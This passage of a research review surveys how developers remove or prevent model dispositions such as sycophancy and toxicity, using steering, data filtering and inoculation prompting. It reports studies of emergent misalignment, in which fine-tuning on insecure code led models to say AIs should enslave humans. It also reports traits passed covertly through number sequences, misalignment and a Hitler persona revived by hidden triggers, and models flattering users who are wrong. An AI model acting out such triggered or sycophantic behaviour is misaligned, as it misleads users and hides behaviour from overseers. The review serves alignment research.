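Qwen's 98% figure warrants some caution because random vectors also made Qwen less sycophantic on average. But the Gemma result suggests that no single direction controls sycophancy. If so, projecting out one direction may leave others that still produce it.

Reducing sycophancy also doesn't guarantee better advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), steering a model against the sycophancy persona vector raised the rate at which it challenged users who deserved it from 16% to only 20%. Steering with a vector built from examples of constructive challenge raised that rate to 39%, but it also raised the rate of unwarranted challenges from 1% to 5%. As with a painting style, something has to replace the trait that is removed, and subtraction doesn't specify what.

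### Taking away flattery but keeping warmth

Warmth is probably the trait developers most want to protect when they reduce flattery. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations whose replies had been rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. Error rates on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. As a check, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better.

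Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes these declines. They used almost ten times as many conversations and added a version with the original replies unchanged. Models trained on that version lost at least as much ability as the warm ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the maths score fell by 14 points with unchanged replies and rose by 2 with warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions, and warm training did much less damage when they matched the training data to the tests.

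However, all three models scored lower on the MASK benchmark after training on the matched data with a uniformly warm tone (from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%). MASK checks, among other things, whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Each model scored higher when trained with a tone that varied with the task than with a uniformly warm one. Warmth may therefore do little general damage but still make a model more likely to give in to pressure.

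These experiments added warmth, whereas a developer fighting flattery wants to remove the flattery without losing warmth. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy did not separate cleanly. Very few of its training examples were warm without being sycophantic, apparently because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. This resembles the problem with Van Gogh's cypresses.

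For text, a developer can write the missing examples, which is far easier than producing paintings Van Gogh never made. In the invented example above, comparing flattering replies at (3, 5) with warm but honest ones at (0, 5) gives w = (3, 0). Subtracting w would remove the extra agreement and leave the warmth at 5, although real activations won't separate this neatly.

### Other side effects of steering

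Protecting warmth would not be enough, because steering usually affects many behaviours at once. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along about 50 directions each and had another model score the results for 67 behaviours. On average, each direction changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. Most of these side effects were modest, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, with responses becoming either more elaborate or more terse.

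The side effects between two behaviours often depended on which one the researchers steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions cannot predict this difference, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The perpendicular directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found are therefore limited evidence that one behaviour can be subtracted without changing others. They measured steering's effects on only three behaviours, and subtracting sycophantic agreement might still change others, such as how thorough a model is.

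Choosing another layer doesn't necessarily reduce interference between traits. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two tone vectors could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the choice of layer determines which traits interfere. But some interference is mild. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also affected carelessness, a correlated trait, but only 18% as much as nervousness.

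Most evaluations would miss damage to behaviours closely related to the one being removed. Goyal and Daumé argue in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers should test these related behaviours separately from fluency and unrelated abilities. For sycophancy, this would include checking that the model still agrees with true claims and still comforts people who are upset.

Instructing the model may work as well as steering it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed a requested concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. But they tested adding concepts, and prompting seems less effective at removing sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on a forced-choice test, including one that explicitly instructed the model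 not to be sycophantic. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 77% of the time.

### How far the comparison with painting styles holds

Dispositions share the features that make painting styles hard to remove. Flattery can affect any part of a reply, as brushwork can cover a whole canvas. People don't agree on where encouragement becomes flattery, and flattery overlaps with warmth as Van Gogh's style overlaps with Munch's. For both styles and dispositions, the examples a developer uses to define what to remove often also contain a similar trait that the developer wants to keep.

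But users usually ask for a style by name, whereas models flatter without being asked. UCE can redirect "Kelly McKernan" to "art", but an ordinary request for feedback on a business plan contains no word to redirect. The explicit-prompt test is therefore of little use for a disposition. Developers have to look for the disposition in ordinary requests and in situations that tend to bring it out, such as when a user repeats a false claim or confides that they are sad. Prompts for these situations are easy to write, and when the claim is factual, a tester can check the answer against the facts, which isn't possible when judging whether a sky looks too much like Van Gogh's.

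An artist may want a model to lose the ability to imitate them, but a developer usually wants to change how a model behaves by default. Users might still have good reasons to ask for flattery, such as a novelist who needs a fawning courtier's speech or a teacher who wants examples to discuss in class. Suppression is a poor result for an artist when the weights are public, but it could be what a chatbot's developer wants, as long as it lasts. The most important test is whether the default survives long conversations and later training. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering by default, which the company had not intended.

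Judging a disposition also requires facts from outside the text. A picture with Van Gogh's brushwork is in his style whatever it shows, but "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. A classifier that uses only the manner of the reply cannot distinguish sycophancy from correct agreement, and an edit that removes agreement altogether removes both. A model that never agreed with anyone would be useless, whereas one that never produces an illustrator's style does the illustrator no harm.

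The retain-only standard is also harder to apply to flattery. A developer could in principle train an image model without a painter's work, but flattery and agreement appear throughout letters, reviews and everyday conversation, so there is no obvious set of examples to leave out. Some of a model's sycophancy also comes from the rewards it receives after learning from text. A more practical control would be a model trained the same way but without a suspect reward signal. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was a rough control of this kind. It lacked the added thumbs-up signal, but also the rest of the update, and OpenAI still wanted to make it less sycophantic.

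## Is a disposition easier to keep out during training than to remove afterwards?

Keeping knowledge of a particular subject out of a language model during training works much better than removing it afterwards, but the evidence for dispositions is mixed. Developers can often stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait that would show in ordinary use, but they have to recognise the trait before training, and it may still appear in certain contexts. In one experiment, leaving toxic text in the training data even made toxicity easier to suppress later.

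### Filtering out knowledge

The best evidence for prevention comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing biology documents that might help someone make a weapon from the training data. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of all documents, while a gentler one first ran some of them through a small classifier. Neither filter noticeably damaged unrelated abilities.

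The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training have usually failed within several hundred. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. The same Wikipedia fine-tuning restored none of the missing knowledge to the filtered models. However, they could still use dangerous facts included in the prompt.

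### Why tendencies may be different

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for tendencies as for knowledge. They also tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on such knowledge.

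This explanation is plausible. A laboratory procedure has many details that a model can't guess, but an insult needs only common words and a hostile attitude, which also appears in novels and court reports. Painting styles seem closer to insults in this respect, since the photograph-trained model in *Opt-In Art* could learn one from about twenty pictures. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers compared models from different projects. They didn't train two models on the same data, with knowledge filtered out for one and a tendency filtered out for the other.

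Filtering training data has some effect on a model's dispositions. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made models generate less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. It also found that removing low-quality text made models generate more toxic text.

### Leaving some toxic text in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct. They trained small models on the same large set of clean web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the data. They then steered each model away from toxicity.

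The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss indicates more unintended damage to the model.

| Model | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
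| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |

As expected, the toxic data made the unsteered model more toxic. But weak steering reduced its toxicity below the level that the clean model reached with strong steering, and did much less damage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also worked better with the toxic data, reducing toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 without it. Above 10% toxic data, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

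The proposed mechanism is a version of entanglement. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features share directions. Li and colleagues measure how far a feature i overlaps with its closest neighbour:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a unit vector giving a feature's direction. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.9, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.9 units of informality, compared with 0.3 units if the overlap is 0.3. The researchers trained a tiny model on artificial sequences, with 12 features in 4 dimensions, and made some features rarer than others. The rare features were more entangled, but became less so as their share of the data grew. A model that sees very little toxic text may therefore represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as other features, which makes it hard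 to remove without affecting them.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect in the larger models, because the researchers didn't report the overlap for them. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect toxicity. Adding toxic data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it increased the number of highly accurate classifiers, which matter most for steering.

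Steering also only suppresses toxicity, so anyone with the weights could switch it off and get a model more toxic than the one trained on clean data. Both models were tested on 200 adversarial prompts, worded by a computer search to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of prompts for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with some toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts that could be chance. The researchers didn't check whether toxicity came back after further training. Adding a little toxic data may be worthwhile for a company that keeps its weights private, but it could be a mistake for one that publishes them.

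### Harmful habits from narrow data

Filtering also depends on recognising which examples will cause harm. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer had a security flaw and came without explanation. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

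On a set of eight questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also rose when a question asked for an answer formatted like code. The researchers selected the questions, so these percentages don't show how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

A filter could probably have caught the insecure code. But when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example for a class, training on the same answers did not make the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. They suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers is what matters. A filter that checked only the answers could not have distinguished the two datasets.

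Other datasets are harder to screen. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless statements of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some emergent misalignment, but training on popular tastes did not. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), subtly wrong advice on subjects such as health and law made a model slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did. A reviewer would be more likely to miss the subtle errors.

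The data are also only part of the cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer who inspects only the dataset would miss this information.

### Learning to like owls from numbers

Subliminal learning is even harder to prevent by filtering. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on them. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction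 had no similar effect.

A teacher with emergent misalignment also passed its misalignment on to the student. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. When the student was trained on worked solutions to school maths problems, filtered to exclude wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

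A short piece of mathematics shows why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's output for any input changes by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how the output depends on the weights. If the student trains to match that output by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

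dᵀ(JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for one small training step. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. In the team's experiments, traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

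A developer can avoid much of the risk by generating training data with an unrelated model, but many companies train new models on the output of their own earlier ones. The effect was less consistent in open models, where preferences for some animals didn't transfer at all. A reply, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only one small training step. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full training, so the practical risk could vary with the training method.

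### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the answers in the training data unchanged and adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The developer trains the model with this instruction, then removes the instruction before people use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

Tan and colleagues tested this on two style-like traits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and all in capitals. Training without any added instruction taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish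 and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

Inoculation did not always separate the two traits so cleanly. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals. In a repeat with a small Qwen model, 35% of answers were in capitalised English under one neutral instruction, and 75% were when the instruction also asked for concise answers.

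Training changes a model mainly where it predicts the data poorly. If p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, standard training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. For example, if a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral instruction and 0.95 when the prompt asks for Spanish, the request reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. Training then does little to make the model write more Spanish in general. The request doesn't make the capital letters in the training text any more predictable, so the model still learns to use them.

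Tan and colleagues tested this with an instruction that had no obvious connection to language. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, each preceded by "You are Alice". The model did not develop a general habit of answering in German, and it still used Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice instruction did not prevent this habit. This supports the idea that an instruction works by making the model expect the trait.

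### Inoculating against sycophancy

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on sycophancy. They trained a small model on conversations in which the user proposed a solution to a maths problem and the assistant praised it, confirmed it and worked through the steps. The user's solution was always correct, so a filter looking for false agreement would have found nothing. The model still learned to confirm wrong solutions, because no user in the data ever made a mistake.

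Most instructions that told the model the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. One of them, "Behave as if the above solution is correct", worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. This fits the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that models represent praise and sycophantic agreement separately, so a developer has to identify which kind of sycophancy the data will teach.

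Testing instructions on the original model can help predict which will work best. Those that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions, so the test didn't help. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance.

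The same problem arises with subliminal learning. When Tan and colleagues repeated the owl experiment, instructions to love owls and to hate owls both blocked the preference, but an instruction to love birds did not. Someone who saw only lists of numbers would have no reason to mention owls.

### When the trait comes back

A model can also learn to show the trait only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions easily brought back traits they had inoculated against, and for this reason they distinguish their method from unlearning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which largely prevents emergent misalignment on the standard questions. But the misalignment returned under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking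 AI". The original GPT-4.1 was not misaligned under the same instructions, so the inoculated model had learned the trait and could still show it.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question had a particular format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, which largely removed the behaviour in nine of them when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was put back, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After inoculation with a second instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so the extent of the problem depends heavily on the instruction's wording.

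Inoculation works better when a model is trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When later given the exact inoculation instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under similar harmless instructions.

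Later work in 2026 confirms that the problem exists, but its severity varies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on the open model Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 under harmless cues, in line with the low rate in the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word as the cue. All the cues it tested increased misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that instructions bring a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training. Developers may be able to use this to search for triggers.

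### Prevention and repair compared

Dubiński and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies on GPT-4o, using the same insecure code and the same kind of ordinary conversations. One mixes the code and conversations during training, and the other trains on the code first and the conversations afterwards. Both appeared to work on the standard questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the model was instructed to format its answers as Python code.

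| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, mixed with conversations | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, mixed with conversations | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 conversations | 0.41% |

Here, repairing the model after training worked much better than diluting the bad examples during training. The first two rows suggest that an imperfect filter would have done little against this trigger, since cutting the share of bad examples from 90% to 20% hardly changed the result. But the conversations may have worked well partly because they came last. The researchers didn't test whether a little more training on code would bring the misalignment back, as further training brought back some erased image concepts.

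No published experiment seems to compare the best form of prevention with the best form of removal for the same disposition. For a fair comparison, researchers would start with two copies of one model and a single dataset. They would filter the data or use inoculation while training the first copy, and steer or retrain the second after it had learned the trait. They would then try to bring the trait back in both, using the same prompts and the same further training, and compare the results with a control model trained only on data that doesn't teach the trait.

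One advantage of acting after training is that developers can see what the model has learned. Before the GPT-4o update, no required test would have shown OpenAI that it needed to inoculate the model against flattery. But fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat, so a developer can train a model, look for unwanted habits, then return to the earlier version and train it again with an instruction or a persona vector that targets those habits. Repeating the first stage of training, when a model processes most of its text, costs far more, so a trait learned then would usually have to be suppressed afterwards.
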